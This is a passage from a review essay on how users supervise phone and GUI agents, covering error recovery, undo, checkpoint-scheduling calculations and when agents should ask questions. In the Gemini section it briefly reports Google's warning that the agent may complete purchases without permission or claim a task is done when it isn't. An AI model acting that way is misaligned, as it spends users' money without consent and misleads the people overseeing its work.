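| Gemma 27B before training | 23.9% | 34 | About 190 |
| Gemma 27B after training | 85.3% | 8 | 8 |

The researchers report that training raised accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over the same models before training, when Gemma predicted an intervention at almost every step. After training, Gemma was exactly as accurate as a program that never predicts one. It was more useful than that program because half of the interventions it predicted did happen, but it still missed 29 of the 37 interventions.

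When the researchers removed the user's actions from the history, Claude's accuracy at predicting interventions fell from 81% to 76%. However, the scores imply that Claude correctly predicted none of the real interventions with either version, so including the user's actions only prevented some false alarms. The test also measured only prediction, so it doesn't show how well an agent continues after the user hands back control.

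For a live test, the researchers added their trained models to CowPilot and called the result PlowPilot. It used the same underlying agent but prompted the user only when it predicted an intervention. Twelve new participants and four of the original 20 tried it. Their ratings were 36.8% higher on average than the earlier ratings of CowPilot. The researchers call this a rise in usefulness, but the figure averages six questions on matters such as control, effort and speed. When asked whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent, users gave CowPilot a neutral 4.05 out of 7 and PlowPilot 5.25.

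This comparison is weak because most of the people who rated PlowPilot had never used CowPilot, and the four who came back may have been the ones who liked it most. The result is also hard to attribute to good timing, since the trained models missed most interventions in the earlier test. Users may have preferred an agent that interrupted them less. Ratings also don't measure whether more tasks succeeded.

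### Which errors agents now fix themselves

Of the reasons for users to step in, errors are the only one that agents can increasingly handle alone. *Agent-SAMA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a phone agent that recovers from errors by going back to the last screen it verified as correct. Before an action, the agent describes the screen it expects to see next. It then compares the real screen with this description to decide whether the action succeeded, changed nothing or led somewhere wrong. If something went wrong, the agent goes back, checking every step on the way, and tries the sub-task again. After two failures, it makes a new plan.

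In one run, the agent had to copy a shop's address from a maps app and tapped the wrong thing. It returned to the search results, where the address was visible, and started copying again.

Agent-SAMA recovered from 71.9% of failed sub-tasks on one set of tasks and 66.7% on another. An earlier version of the paper, *MAPLE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives the counts behind these rates, from tests on a Pixel 7 Pro:

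| Test | Agent-SAMA | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Eval-E, 25 tasks | 23 of 32 | 33 of 49 |
| SPA-Bench, 20 tasks | 42 of 63 | 37 of 70 |

The comparison agent did nearly as well on the first set, so going back to a verified screen may improve only slightly on other recovery methods. Both agents used models from 2024, and current models would probably recover more often.

UIAnchor matches its remedy to the error. It can go back, reopen the app or try another action after ruling out the one that failed, and it makes a new plan only if these remedies don't work. Zhou and colleagues criticize MobileGPT for leaving repairs to the user, which they say interrupts the task and doesn't help with brief errors the agent could handle alone.

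All this depends on the agent noticing the error. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on desktop computers with 1,216 cases from their GUI-RobustEval benchmark. Experts found the step where a real run first went wrong. The researchers then replayed the run up to and including that error, or one, three or five steps beyond it, and let an agent take over with both the error and the history that led to it.

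Qwen3-VL-Plus, one of the better models, recognized the error at once in 65% of cases. It completed 55% of tasks when it took over immediately after the error, but only 34% when it took over after five more steps. GPT-5.1 recognized 34% of the errors, and its success rate fell from 23% to 11% with the same delay. Newer models may do better, but every model in the comparison did worse as the error went on. Bu and colleagues also found that agents recovered much more easily from badly executed actions than from errors in planning or in judging their own progress, so an agent is more likely to recover from tapping the wrong button than from wrongly believing it has already sent a message.

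Agents also seldom return to an earlier state unless someone tells them to. Bang and colleagues took successful desktop runs, led the agent off course and then let it continue. They checked whether it had returned to the earlier state by replaying the rest of the original actions and seeing if the task still succeeded. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model they tested, returned less than 1% of the time. When the researchers showed agents the earlier state and told them to go back to it, the success rate rose by about 18 percentage points on average. An agent can also correct its course without going back, so EvoCUA-32B may still have completed some of the other tasks.

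Going back can also make matters worse if the agent does it badly. When the researchers added such returns to complete tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each figure averages only two runs, so either change could be due to chance.

The history an agent receives seems to matter too. Without returns to an earlier point, the small model Qwen3.5-9B completed 39.4% of tasks. With them, it completed 44.3% if the history stopped at that point, but 40.5% if the history also included the mistakes made afterward. If this holds for takeovers, an agent should get a clear account of what the user changed, but perhaps not every earlier failed attempt.

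On this evidence, agents can often fix an error that shows on the next screen, such as a tap that did nothing or opened the wrong page. They are less reliable when the plan is wrong, and they can't work out a preference that the user never stated.

### What can and can't be undone

Returning to an earlier screen doesn't undo what happened in between. If the agent has sent Bob the wrong time, the Back button leads to the chat list but the message is still in Bob's chat. Yang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of action:

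| Kind of action | What the user or agent can do afterwards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Restore the earlier state completely | Ticking a box in a form not yet submitted; typing a draft |
| Compensatable | Counteract the effect with another action | Sending a notice that a second notice can cancel |
| Irreversible | Nothing that restores the earlier state | Completing a payment; deleting an account and its archive |

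A sent message can belong to either of the last two groups. If Bob gets the wrong departure time, a correction may solve the problem as long as he reads it before he leaves for the station. If the message reveals a secret to the "Bob's birthday" group chat, a second message can't undo that. Payments are similar because a shop may give a refund, but the user can't count on one. A user who notices an error should stop the agent before such an action, because it may be impossible to repair afterwards.

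TaskVM tracks what has happened in the apps as well as what the agent plans to do. If the user wants to postpone a meeting by a day, for example, the calendar entry and the announcement to the team must change, but a flight booking must stay as it is. TaskVM lists the values the user wants, the ones that must not change and the ones now visible in the apps. Before the task counts as finished, a verifier checks new screenshots against this list. It runs on the same model as the agent but doesn't see the agent's reasoning.

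If the user asks to undo part of the run, TaskVM goes through its record of completed actions. It reverses what it can and takes compensating steps where possible, such as sending a cancellation. Before undoing anything, it shows the user which effects it can't undo.

Yang and colleagues tested TaskVM on 36 automated tasks involving several apps. It fully completed 21, compared with 18 and 17 for two agents that used the same model without TaskVM. TaskVM restored an earlier state in 4 of the 6 cases that called for it. Because the other agents had no undo command, they failed in all such cases, 3 for one agent and 5 for the other. These samples are small. TaskVM's checks also made it slower, at about nine minutes per task on average, compared with three to four for the other agents.

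In a second study, 37 people supervised an agent with both TaskVM and an ordinary chat window. The agent's steps were prerecorded, so it behaved the same way with both. Participants rated their control over recovery at 5.6 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.6 with the chat. Eleven used TaskVM's undo command, mostly in tasks that did not call for it, while two undid something through the chat.

People felt more in control, but the same number of scored interventions, 18 of 35, had produced the right result by the end of the task with each interface. The researchers take this as a sign that neither interface had an easier test, not as a measure of how well the two work. Still, it gives no reason to think that feeling more in control led to better repairs.

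### Controls in phone agents on sale

Google's Gemini can carry out tasks in some Android apps, such as booking a ride or ordering food. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) announced the feature on 25 February for the Pixel 10, Pixel 10 Pro and Samsung Galaxy S26, at first in the US and Korea. Gemini works in a virtual phone that runs in the background on the real one, so the user can do other things in the meantime. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the help page for the feature, describes these controls:

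| Control | How it works |
|---|---|
| Watch | "View progress" opens a live view of the virtual phone. |
| Stop | "Stop task" is available in the chat and in the notification. |
| Take over | "Take control" lets the user operate the virtual phone. Gemini may also ask the user to take over to sign in, create an account, enter a password or payment details, or complete a transaction. |
| Approve | The user may have to confirm Gemini's plan before it starts, and can ask for changes. Gemini also aims to ask before certain actions, such as messaging a driver or changing a delivery address. |

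The instructions for taking over from Gemini end with "Complete your steps". They don't explain how to hand the task back or how Gemini finds out what the user has done. They also don't mention an undo command, and stopping a task doesn't undo the steps already taken. If Gemini prepares an order that the user doesn't complete, the items may stay in the cart.

Google's statements about payment are inconsistent. According to *Task Assistance with Gemini*, a page in Google's online shop, Gemini "never spends your money" until the user has reviewed the details and tapped to confirm. But on the help page, Google warns that Gemini may complete a purchase without permission and that the user is responsible for its mistakes. Gemini may also report that a task is done when it isn't, or ask the user to take over a step that it could do itself. Google calls monitoring the most important protection against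 these risks, but having to monitor Gemini removes part of the benefit of letting it work in the background.

On 12 May 2026, Google announced a broader set of features called Gemini Intelligence, planned for selected Android devices that summer. According to Kantra (2026), the agent does the whole task and the user confirms with a single tap at the end. A progress bar lets the user stop the agent at any time, according to Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android*. The final tap is quick, but it comes after the agent has made all its choices, so the user has to find any error on the final screen.

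These controls also depend on the user being able to reach the agent. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that a user who is offline may not be able to stop a scheduled task in Gemini Agent, a separate product that works in a web browser.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on 1 December 2025. The assistant can book tickets, compare prices and place orders across apps. It needs the phone manufacturer's permission because it works at the operating-system level, according to Caixin's *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant* (2025).

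Four days later, the Doubao team announced limits on the assistant. TMTPost's *AI Assistant “Doubao” to Tighten Rules on Automated Smartphone Operations* (2025) lists restrictions on financial apps, some uses in games, and automated collection of points and rewards. The team temporarily switched off the assistant's ability to operate banking and payment apps, according to Longport's *Doubao seizes the entrance, poked the hornet's nest*. Gemini can prepare an order and leave the payment to the user, but under Doubao's December 2025 rules, the user had to do everything in a banking app by hand, including harmless steps such as checking a balance.

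## How often users should check the agent's work

A user who watches every tap gains little from having an agent. The agent can instead stop at checkpoints, planned pauses where the user confirms that the work so far is correct. An early error can waste the rest of the run if there are too few checkpoints, but checking too often takes up the time that the agent should save.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, expressed this trade-off as a calculation and tested the result with 48 people. They studied web and desktop agents and a simulation, not phones, but the calculation requires only a success rate and a few timings, so it can also be applied to a phone agent.

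### How eight people looked for errors

The calculation is based on a pattern in how people deal with an agent's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found it by giving eight people five tasks and three agents: Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. Participants planned a trip, filled an online cart with pizza ingredients, turned invoices into a spreadsheet, edited an image and cooked in the video game Overcooked. They checked every step of the first task. They checked the other four only at the end, describing aloud how they judged the result and looked for the mistake.

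The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it did. In the travel task, for example, the list showed a click on 4 July while the screenshot showed 9 July. Participants usually handled errors in four stages:

1. Confirmation: they compared the final screen with what they wanted.
2. Diagnosis: if it was wrong, they went through the run from the beginning until they found the first faulty step.
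3. Correction: they told the agent how to fix that step.
4. Redo: they waited while the agent repeated the work from that step to the end.

Participants confirmed the result in all 40 runs, but the researchers had told them to. Diagnosis occurred in 35 runs and correction in 33. In five runs, participants failed to identify an existing error. Three of these involved Overcooked, and in those runs participants saw that the result was wrong but overlooked the original mistake because they had expected the agent to correct itself. Two people who knew the game well skipped most of the diagnosis and went straight to the likely fault. In two of the invoice runs, participants downloaded the file and fixed small mistakes themselves.

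Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Six said that even when they could take over at any time, they were still unsure when to check. One said they would "rather do it myself" than check every step.

### The expected time between two checks

Suppose the user has confirmed the work up to step i, and the agent will next stop after step j. The expected time from step i to the end of the task is

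T[i, j] = c + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × (D + K + R + V(m − 1))

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. If all steps have the same chance of success p, and inspecting and redoing one step take d and r seconds, the terms are:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Time to confirm the work at step j | c |
| P(no error) | Chance that every step since i is right | pʲ⁻ⁱ |
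| V(j) | Shortest expected time from step j to the end | From the same formula |
| P(first error at m) | Chance that the steps before m are right and m is wrong | pᵐ⁻ⁱ⁻¹ × (1 − p) |
| D | Diagnosis: inspecting each step from i + 1 to m | (m − i) × d |
| K | Correction: telling the agent how to fix step m | Same for any schedule |
| R | Redo: repeating steps m to j | (j − m + 1) × r |
| V(m − 1) | Shortest expected time from the last correct step | From the same formula |

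The last term accounts for steps that fail again after the redo. The calculation assumes that the user's correction does not change a step's chance of success. Zhou and colleagues leave out K when they choose checkpoints, because the user has to correct every error under any schedule. The formula also leaves out the first execution of each step, which takes the same time wherever the checkpoints are.

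### Working backwards from the last step

V(j) is the answer for a shorter task, so the calculation starts at the end, where no work remains and V is zero. One step before the end, the only possible checkpoint is the final one. Two steps before the end, the agent can stop after one step or two, and the calculation uses the option with the lower T. It continues this way back to the start, storing the best next checkpoint for each step.

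If the first step after i fails, the user returns to i, so V(i) appears on both sides of the equation. The chance of this is 1 − p wherever the next checkpoint is. To find V(i), we can therefore add up the other terms for each possible next checkpoint, take the smallest total and divide it by p.

A 12-step task that always ends with a check has 2,048 possible checking schedules, but this method compares only 78 intervals. After an error, the software looks up the stored checkpoint for the step the user has returned to. If the agent changes its plan, the software repeats the calculation for the remaining steps.

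### A two-step example

Suppose a task has two steps, each with an 80% chance of success. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step take one second each, and correction takes no time. When only the second step remains, the user spends a second confirming it. One time in five, they also need a second for diagnosis and a second for the redo, and then face the same check again:

V(1) = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + V(1)), so V(1) = 1.75 seconds

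With a check after each step, the first step takes as long as the second, for a total of 3.50 seconds. With a check only at the end, the expected time E is

E = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + E) + 0.16 × (2 + 1 + 1.75), so E = 2.95 seconds

The first bracket covers an error in step 1, with one step to inspect and two to redo. The second covers an error in step 2, with two steps to inspect and one to redo. The result changes with the redo time and the success rate:

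| Success per step | Redo time per step | Check only at the end | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 s | **2.95 s** | 3.50 s |
| 80% | 10 s | 9.70 s | **8.00 s** |
| 99% | 10 s | **1.35 s** | 2.24 s |

The middle check adds one confirmation on average. In return, the agent doesn't have to redo step 2 each time step 1 was wrong, and the user doesn't have to inspect step 1 again when the error is in step 2. The middle check saves time if

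(1 − p) × (r / p + d) > c

For the three rows of the table, the left side is 0.45, 2.70 and 0.11 seconds, while a confirmation takes one second, so the middle check saves time only in the second row. It saves time there, but not in the first row, because redoing a step takes longer. At 80% success, the middle check saves time once a redo takes more than 3.2 seconds. In the third row it no longer saves time because errors are rare. With ten-second redos, the middle check stops saving time once the success rate exceeds about 91.6%.

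### How far apart the checks should be

In their simulations of image editing, Zhou and colleagues use 10 seconds for a confirmation, 3 seconds for inspecting a step and 10 seconds for redoing one, with a 91% chance that each step succeeds. For a 12-step task, the recursion then places checks after steps 4, 8 and 12. With this schedule, confirming, diagnosing and redoing take an expected 78 seconds in total, compared with 116 seconds with a check only at the end and 147 seconds with a check after every step.

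A shortcut gives almost the same spacing. When errors are fairly rare, an interval of k steps contains one with a probability of about k × (1 − p). On average, the user then inspects half of the interval and the agent redoes half. The time per step is therefore about c / k + (1 − p) × k × (r + d) / 2, which is lowest when

k ≈ √(2c / ((1 − p) × (r + d)))

For the image-editing task, this gives one check every 4.1 steps. Because of the square root, if an agent makes a quarter as many errors, users need to check it half as often.

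Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived a similar law for automatic checks. In their setup, the agent repeats all the steps since the last check if any of them contains an error. They tested the law with GPT-6 Astra on 16-step arithmetic problems, where the model got about 5% of steps wrong. When a check took as much work as 1, 4 or 16 steps, the interval that required the least total work, of the intervals they tried, was 4, 8 or 16 steps respectively, as the law predicted.

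Their law has an exception that could matter when people do the checking. If the effort of a check is proportional to the number of steps it covers, checking every step is best. A person may need longer to review ten steps than one, but each check also interrupts what they are doing, however little there is to review.

### What the 48-person experiment measured

Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with a single check at the end. The 48 participants came from a university community, and 85% of them used language models at least weekly. They supervised a simulated agent with fixed timings and planted errors copied from real failures. In the shopping task, for example, the agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item. To repair a run, the user looked through the screenshots and marked the first wrong step, and the agent redid the work from there.

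Each participant did all three tasks with both methods, plus one run without an error. The reported averages and savings imply these times:

| Task | Steps | Success per step | Redo time per step | Check only at the end | Intermediate checks | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 20 s | 272.9 s | 225.3 s | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 s | 233.3 s | 215.9 s | 7.5% |
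| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 10 s | 313.5 s | 264.5 s | 15.6% |
| Reported overall average | | | | 264.70 s | 228.86 s | 13.54% |

The overall averages evidently give Overcooked less weight than the other tasks, but equal weights would produce about the same saving, 13.9%.

The time saved by intermediate checks depended on when the error occurred. The checks cut total time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. If an early error goes unnoticed until the end, the agent has to redo nearly everything. When the error comes late, the agent has little to redo, but the user has already spent time on the earlier checks.

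Participants saved time mainly by waiting less for the agent. The agent's execution took 78% of the average run, confirmation 13% and diagnosis 9%. With intermediate checks, participants spent more time confirming in total, although each confirmation was 38% shorter. Diagnosis time fell by 17% and redo time by 22%.

Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. Several said that when they discovered an error at the end, they had no idea where to start looking, so diagnosis mattered more to them than its share of the time suggests.

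The measured saving is probably larger than users would see in everyday use, because it comes only from runs with an error. Each participant did the error-free run with just one of the two methods, so the paired comparison could not include it. At the success rates in the table, about a third of runs would have no error, and in those the extra checks would only add time.

If the extra checks add 20 seconds to an error-free run, the average saving falls from 36 seconds per run to about 17. Under the same assumption, the checks would take more time than they saved if the agent failed in fewer than 36% of runs. Participants may also have been keener to check than they would be at home, because six out of seven runs were faulty.

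### Why nobody checked every step

The experiment had no group that checked every step, so it can't show that the calculated schedule is better than constant checking. Zhou and colleagues chose the single check at the end because most current agents work that way. They argued that no existing product offered a standard design for intermediate checks, and that inventing their own schedules would add conditions to the experiment without giving a principled comparison.

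They compared other schedules in simulations instead, with 5,000 runs for each schedule. Each step had a fixed probability of being a checkpoint, which they varied so that the average number of checks ranged from about one per run to one per step. In all three tasks, total time was high with very few or very many checks and lowest in between. The calculated schedule was slightly faster than the best random one. Both had the same number of checks, so the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact placement.

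These simulations use the same assumptions as the calculation, so they can't test whether people behave as predicted. The assumed confirmation time is particularly important. The 147 seconds for checking every step of the image-editing task include 10 seconds to confirm each step, the same time assumed for confirming four steps together. If people could confirm a single step in less than about 4.8 seconds, checking every step would be faster than checking every fourth. This is quite possible, since inspecting a step during diagnosis is assumed to take only 3 seconds in the same simulation.

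In the study by He and colleagues, some participants had to approve each of the agent's actions. Of the 124 people in these groups, 114 changed at least one of the agent's choices. But approval alone barely changed the average success rate, and it increased the effort people reported. The study had no group with fewer checks, so it doesn't show which frequency would have worked best.

### Errors that don't spoil the rest of the run

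Real agents often correct themselves, whereas in the calculation one error makes every later step wrong. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs and found that agents recovered without help from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. Recovery typically took two steps on the desktop and three on the web. In desktop tasks, the recovery rate was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

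Checking right after an error may therefore interrupt an agent that was about to fix it. If the agent fixed 55% of its errors without any loss of time or work, checks would be about one and a half times as far apart under the shortcut formula.

Tests on emulated phones also show that agents can still complete a task after making an error. *AndroidFlux* restored 312 AndroidWorld runs to the point just after the agent's first error, selecting only errors from which recovery was possible. The agent system MobileRun completed 67% of them, compared with 40% for the same language model without MobileRun.

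The effects of two kinds of help, averaged over many agents, depended on when the error came. Taking an agent back to just before its error raised success by 8.8 percentage points when the error came after at most three steps, but by only 3.4 points when it came after seven or more. Giving the agent a good next action instead of a bad one made almost no difference after an early error but added 5.9 points after a late one. Taking the agent back therefore suits early errors best, while telling it what to do next may be enough for a late one.

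Long tasks fit the calculation's assumptions more closely. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, studied 619 failed runs from desktop tasks that averaged more than 60 steps. The decisive errors typically went unnoticed for 17 steps, and 60% were noticed only at the last step. Most were mistakes in reading information, planning or deciding when to stop, and these left the screen looking plausible.

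Waiting made these errors harder to repair. GPT 5.5 recovered unaided in 26% of cases when it resumed right after its own error, in 14% when it resumed 15 steps later and in none after 20 steps, though these figures come from only 27 failures. Across the models, telling the agent where the fault was helped much more than telling it only that something was wrong. This is a good reason for users to locate the fault themselves, but they have to compare the work with their request, because the screen may show no sign of an error.

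### Checks that miss the error

The calculation also assumes that users recognize every error at a checkpoint, but participants in the Microsoft research missed about half of the wrong answers. A check that catches half of the errors takes as long as one that catches them all but prevents only about half as much rework.

A missed error can also make later diagnosis harder. Once the user confirms a step, the method treats everything before it as correct and starts the next search after it. For example, a user might approve the first part of a run even though the agent has opened "Bob's birthday" instead of the chat with Bob. If the user later notices a problem, they will search only the steps after the approved part and miss the original error.

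A person who approves everything finishes sooner, so you can't detect this problem from completion time. Because Zhou and colleagues did not report how many wrong results their participants approved, we can't tell from the 13.54% reduction in completion time whether intermediate checks also made the results more accurate.

Frequent checks can make people less careful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with coding agents. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide well, for example because it named a command but not its effect on the user's files. On a phone, "Send 'Train leaves at 9:40' to Bob Lee?" is a better prompt than "Continue?" because it shows the message and the recipient.

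Careless approvals could also distort the schedule of checks. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with success rates from benchmarks and updating them after each success or failure. But according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examined how software practitioners decide what to permit, repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or time pressure. If the software counted every approval as a success, it would overestimate the agent's accuracy and ask for fewer checks when the user had stopped paying attention.

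### Costs other than time

The calculation gives a second of waiting the same weight as a second of checking. That makes sense if the user sits and watches, but not if the agent works in the background while the user does something else. If a second of waiting bothers the user only a tenth as much as a second of checking, the ten-second redo in the two-step example counts as only one second of checking, and a single check at the end is again the better choice. An intermediate check could also slow down the whole task if the agent stopped to wait for it while the user was away from the phone.

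Some errors do far more harm than wasting the time it takes to redo a step, especially if the user can't undo the action. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent will send a message to the wrong person, and that sorting it out would take half an hour. The expected loss is 18 seconds, so a 10-second check that reliably catches the mistake is worthwhile. But the user has to check before the agent taps Send, whereas in the calculation, checks come after completed steps. Zhou and colleagues propose mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions as future work.

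Participants, too, wanted more checks for important tasks than for trivial ones. One described trip planning as important and adding groceries to a cart as trivial. However, a task's importance is a poor guide to how often an agent fails at it. Many participants considered shopping trivial, but it had the lowest success rate per step of the three tasks.

### What changes as agents become more accurate

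Zhou and colleagues calculated the best schedule of checks for a 16-step version of the image-editing task at different per-step success rates. At 70% or below, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step. Above 80%, the number of checks falls quickly, and at 99% only the final check remains.

Many phone tasks are now in that last range. With 99.8% success per step and the image-editing timings, the shortcut formula gives a check about every 28 steps, which is more than twice the length of a thirteen-step task. For such a task, the user would need to check only the result and any action they couldn't undo.

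Longer tasks can still justify a check along the way. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of Hu and colleagues' tasks. If its errors were spread evenly over 60 steps, it would get each step right about 99.7% of the time. With the same timings, a check would then be justified roughly every 24 steps.

Errors are seldom spread so evenly. In another simulation, Zhou and colleagues lowered the success rate to 75% for steps 6 to 9 of a 16-step task and kept it at 90% or more for the other steps. The best schedule concentrated its checks on steps 6 to 9. Similarly, if an agent works well in the train app but often opens the wrong chat, the user could let it look up the departure time unchecked, then check the recipient before it sends the message.

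## When the agent should stop and ask

A scheduled checkpoint interrupts the user whether or not anything is in doubt. An agent can also stop because of what it finds on the current screen. For example, if the user asks the agent to tell Bob when the train leaves, it might look up the time without stopping, then find two Bobs in the contacts and ask which one to message.

An agent can have four reasons to ask:

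| Reason | Example | What could go wrong without a question |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | "Send Bob a message" doesn't include the message | The agent has to invent something |
| Choice of preference | Three flavours of sparkling water share the lowest price | Any of them fits the request, but the user may want a particular one |
| Low confidence | The agent can't tell which icon opens the search filters | The next action may be wrong |
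| Risky or private action | The next tap pays for an order or shares the user's location | The action is probably right, but a mistake would be serious |

An agent over-asks when it interrupts the user but could have proceeded correctly, and under-asks when it proceeds but should have consulted the user. It could avoid all over-asking by never asking, or all under-asking by asking at every step, but a useful agent has to accept some of both errors.

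### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose the agent would make a mistake with probability p if it didn't ask, and the mistake would cost the user L, measured here in seconds of repair. A question costs c, the time the user needs to read and answer it. If the probability of a mistake after the answer is p′, the expected cost is p × L without the question and c + p′ × L with it. The question is worthwhile if

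(p − p′) × L > c

If the answer would remove the error completely, p′ is zero and the rule becomes

p × L > c, or p > c / L

Two invented examples show how much the threshold c / L can vary. In both, a question takes the user eight seconds.

- **Low stakes.** The user asks for the song "Yesterday", and the agent is 80% sure they want the Beatles' version. Changing the song takes ten seconds, so the expected loss is two seconds and the agent should just play it. A question would be worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake were above 80%.
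- **High stakes.** The user says "Pay Bob £50 for the tickets", and the agent is 98% sure which Bob they mean. Recovering money from the wrong person takes an hour, so the expected loss is 72 seconds and the agent should ask. It should skip the question only if it is more than about 99.8% sure.

A missing detail or low confidence raises p, the chance of a wrong choice, while a risky action raises L, the loss from a wrong choice. If the agent picks at random among three equally cheap flavours, it misses the user's favourite two times in three, but the loss is usually small. A user who doesn't care about the flavour loses nothing, so the right threshold for asking differs between users. Users could set the threshold themselves, or the agent could estimate it from their past interventions.

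The question also has to reduce the risk of error. If users notice a wrong recipient only half the time, asking about the payment saves 36 seconds instead of 72, which is still worthwhile. But asking "Is this the right button?" may not help if the user doesn't know the app.

### Google's study of phone agents

To apply the rule, an agent must recognize when it needs the user. In *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation* (2025), Kahlon, Galgani and colleagues tested this ability at Google. At each step, a model received the request, the current screen and the previous actions. It had to decide whether to contact the user and, if so, write the message.

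The study defines a necessary question narrowly. It assumes that the agent can operate any app and so never needs help with navigation. The agent also has no general policy of confirming payments or other sensitive actions, and it asks only when its next action depends on the answer. If the user orders size 44 shoes, for example, the agent asks about the brand only when it reaches the brand menu. The study therefore covers mainly questions about missing details and preferences, and leaves out questions the agent might ask because its confidence is low.

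The test dataset, AndroidInteraction, contains 772 recordings of people doing tasks on real phones, with 3,605 steps in more than 250 apps. Two annotators imagined that they were operating the phone for a stranger and marked the first step where they would have to contact that person. They marked such a step in 27.5% of the recordings, or about 6% of all steps.

They also scored each question from 1 to 5 for necessity. Asking which of several plant photos to identify scored 5, asking whether to allow an app's notifications scored 3, and asking whether to use the default download folder scored 1. The two annotators agreed only moderately on when to ask in the 200 recordings they both labelled (Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some disagreement about timing is unavoidable, even between people.

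In a sample of 100 questions, the agent requested information in 89, asked for confirmation in seven and reported that the task was impossible in four. The user could answer 74 of the 100 by choosing from a list, which takes a single tap on a phone. Only 20% of all questions came up before the first action, partly because, under the definition, the agent waits to ask each question until it needs the answer.

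The researchers tested several versions of Gemini 1.5, which is now an old model. The last column below assumes that six steps in 100 call for a question:

| Version | Necessary questions it asked | Share of its questions that were necessary | Questions per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen text, one stage, no examples | 84% | 8% | About 63 |
| Screen text, two stages, with examples | 35% | 19% | About 11 |
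| Text and screenshot, two stages, with examples | 62% | 16% | About 23 |

The two-stage versions listed plausible next actions before deciding whether to ask. The version with screenshots was the best compromise, but it would still ask roughly one question per task, and five out of six would be unnecessary. Many of the unnecessary ones were confirmations or questions about navigation. A real agent unsure of its next action could reasonably ask some of these, so the definition probably exaggerates the over-asking.

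Knowing when to ask was a much bigger problem than knowing what to say. When that version asked at the right step, its message matched the annotator's meaning 88% of the time. Newer models operate apps far better, but PhoneBuddy's score of 39% on vivo's test suggests that some still struggle to decide when to ask.

### Training agents to recognize when to ask

One way to improve the timing of questions is to train an agent on examples of situations that call for one. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, trained an agent that reads the request and a screenshot and sorts the screen into one of five groups: normal, missing information, several valid choices, sensitive action, or a fault such as a lost connection. The agent must ask whenever the screen isn't normal, regardless of how likely or serious a mistake would be. It then acts on the answer and can't ask again at that step.

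The researchers collected 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, computers and websites, and the reported scores imply that they tested on 187 of them. Their larger model chose the right action in 73.8% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the best existing model. But its scores for the five groups of cases work out to about 70% overall, so the gain may be closer to 16 percentage points than 20. It did best on sensitive actions (94%) and worst on screens with several valid choices (48%). On normal screens it scored 70%, slightly below the best existing model's 72%.

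Wu and colleagues measured how often the agent acted correctly and classified screens correctly, but not how many questions it asked. The VeriOS test also contains far more situations that call for a question than ordinary use does, so an agent can do well on it and still ask too often on a real phone. Suppose an agent asks on 80% of the screens that call for a question and on 20% of the others. In the VeriOS test, where 56% of screens call for a question, about 84% of the agent's questions would be necessary. If only 6% of screens called for one, as in Google's recordings, about 20% of its questions would be necessary.

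Ai, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *InquireMobile*, addressed over-asking with a second stage of training. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which reads the request and the screen and then chooses one of nine actions, including calling the user. In the first stage, the model learned from 975 example screens where it should call the user and 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, it tried actions and received rewards for choosing the right type of action and getting the details right.

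The researchers tested the model on an emulator and two real phones with 190 requests, all designed to require the user's help. In some, the app was logged out. Others were vague remarks such as "One of my socks is torn". The reported percentages imply these counts:

| Training | Requests with the right question at the right time | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Examples only | 53 | 4 |
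| Rewards only | 10 | 11 |
| Examples, then rewards | 100 | 15 |

The model trained on examples alone asked for confirmation even when the user wanted it to carry on. Adding rewards nearly doubled the number of well-timed questions, but the agent still completed only 15 tasks. The best comparison system, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 12. The trained model often tapped the wrong place or opened the wrong app, which a good answer from the user doesn't prevent.

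About 200 people recruited in stations, schools and shopping malls rated the models from 0 to 5. The fully trained model scored 2.25. The one trained only on examples scored 1.45, and participants complained that its repeated requests were redundant. GUI-R1-3B, which seldom asked at the right time, scored 1.80. People seem to have preferred an agent that rarely asked to one that kept asking without making progress. Ai and colleagues' measures don't include the number of questions, so these ratings are the best evidence of how much their training reduced over-asking.

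### Pausing when the user has a choice

The VeriOS agent did worst on screens with several valid choices, the main focus of *Morae*. Its designers first gave four blind or low-vision people an ordinary web agent for a week and collected 638 requests. Of the 576 requests the agent could attempt, 19% left out details that the task required, and 13% could be met by several options.

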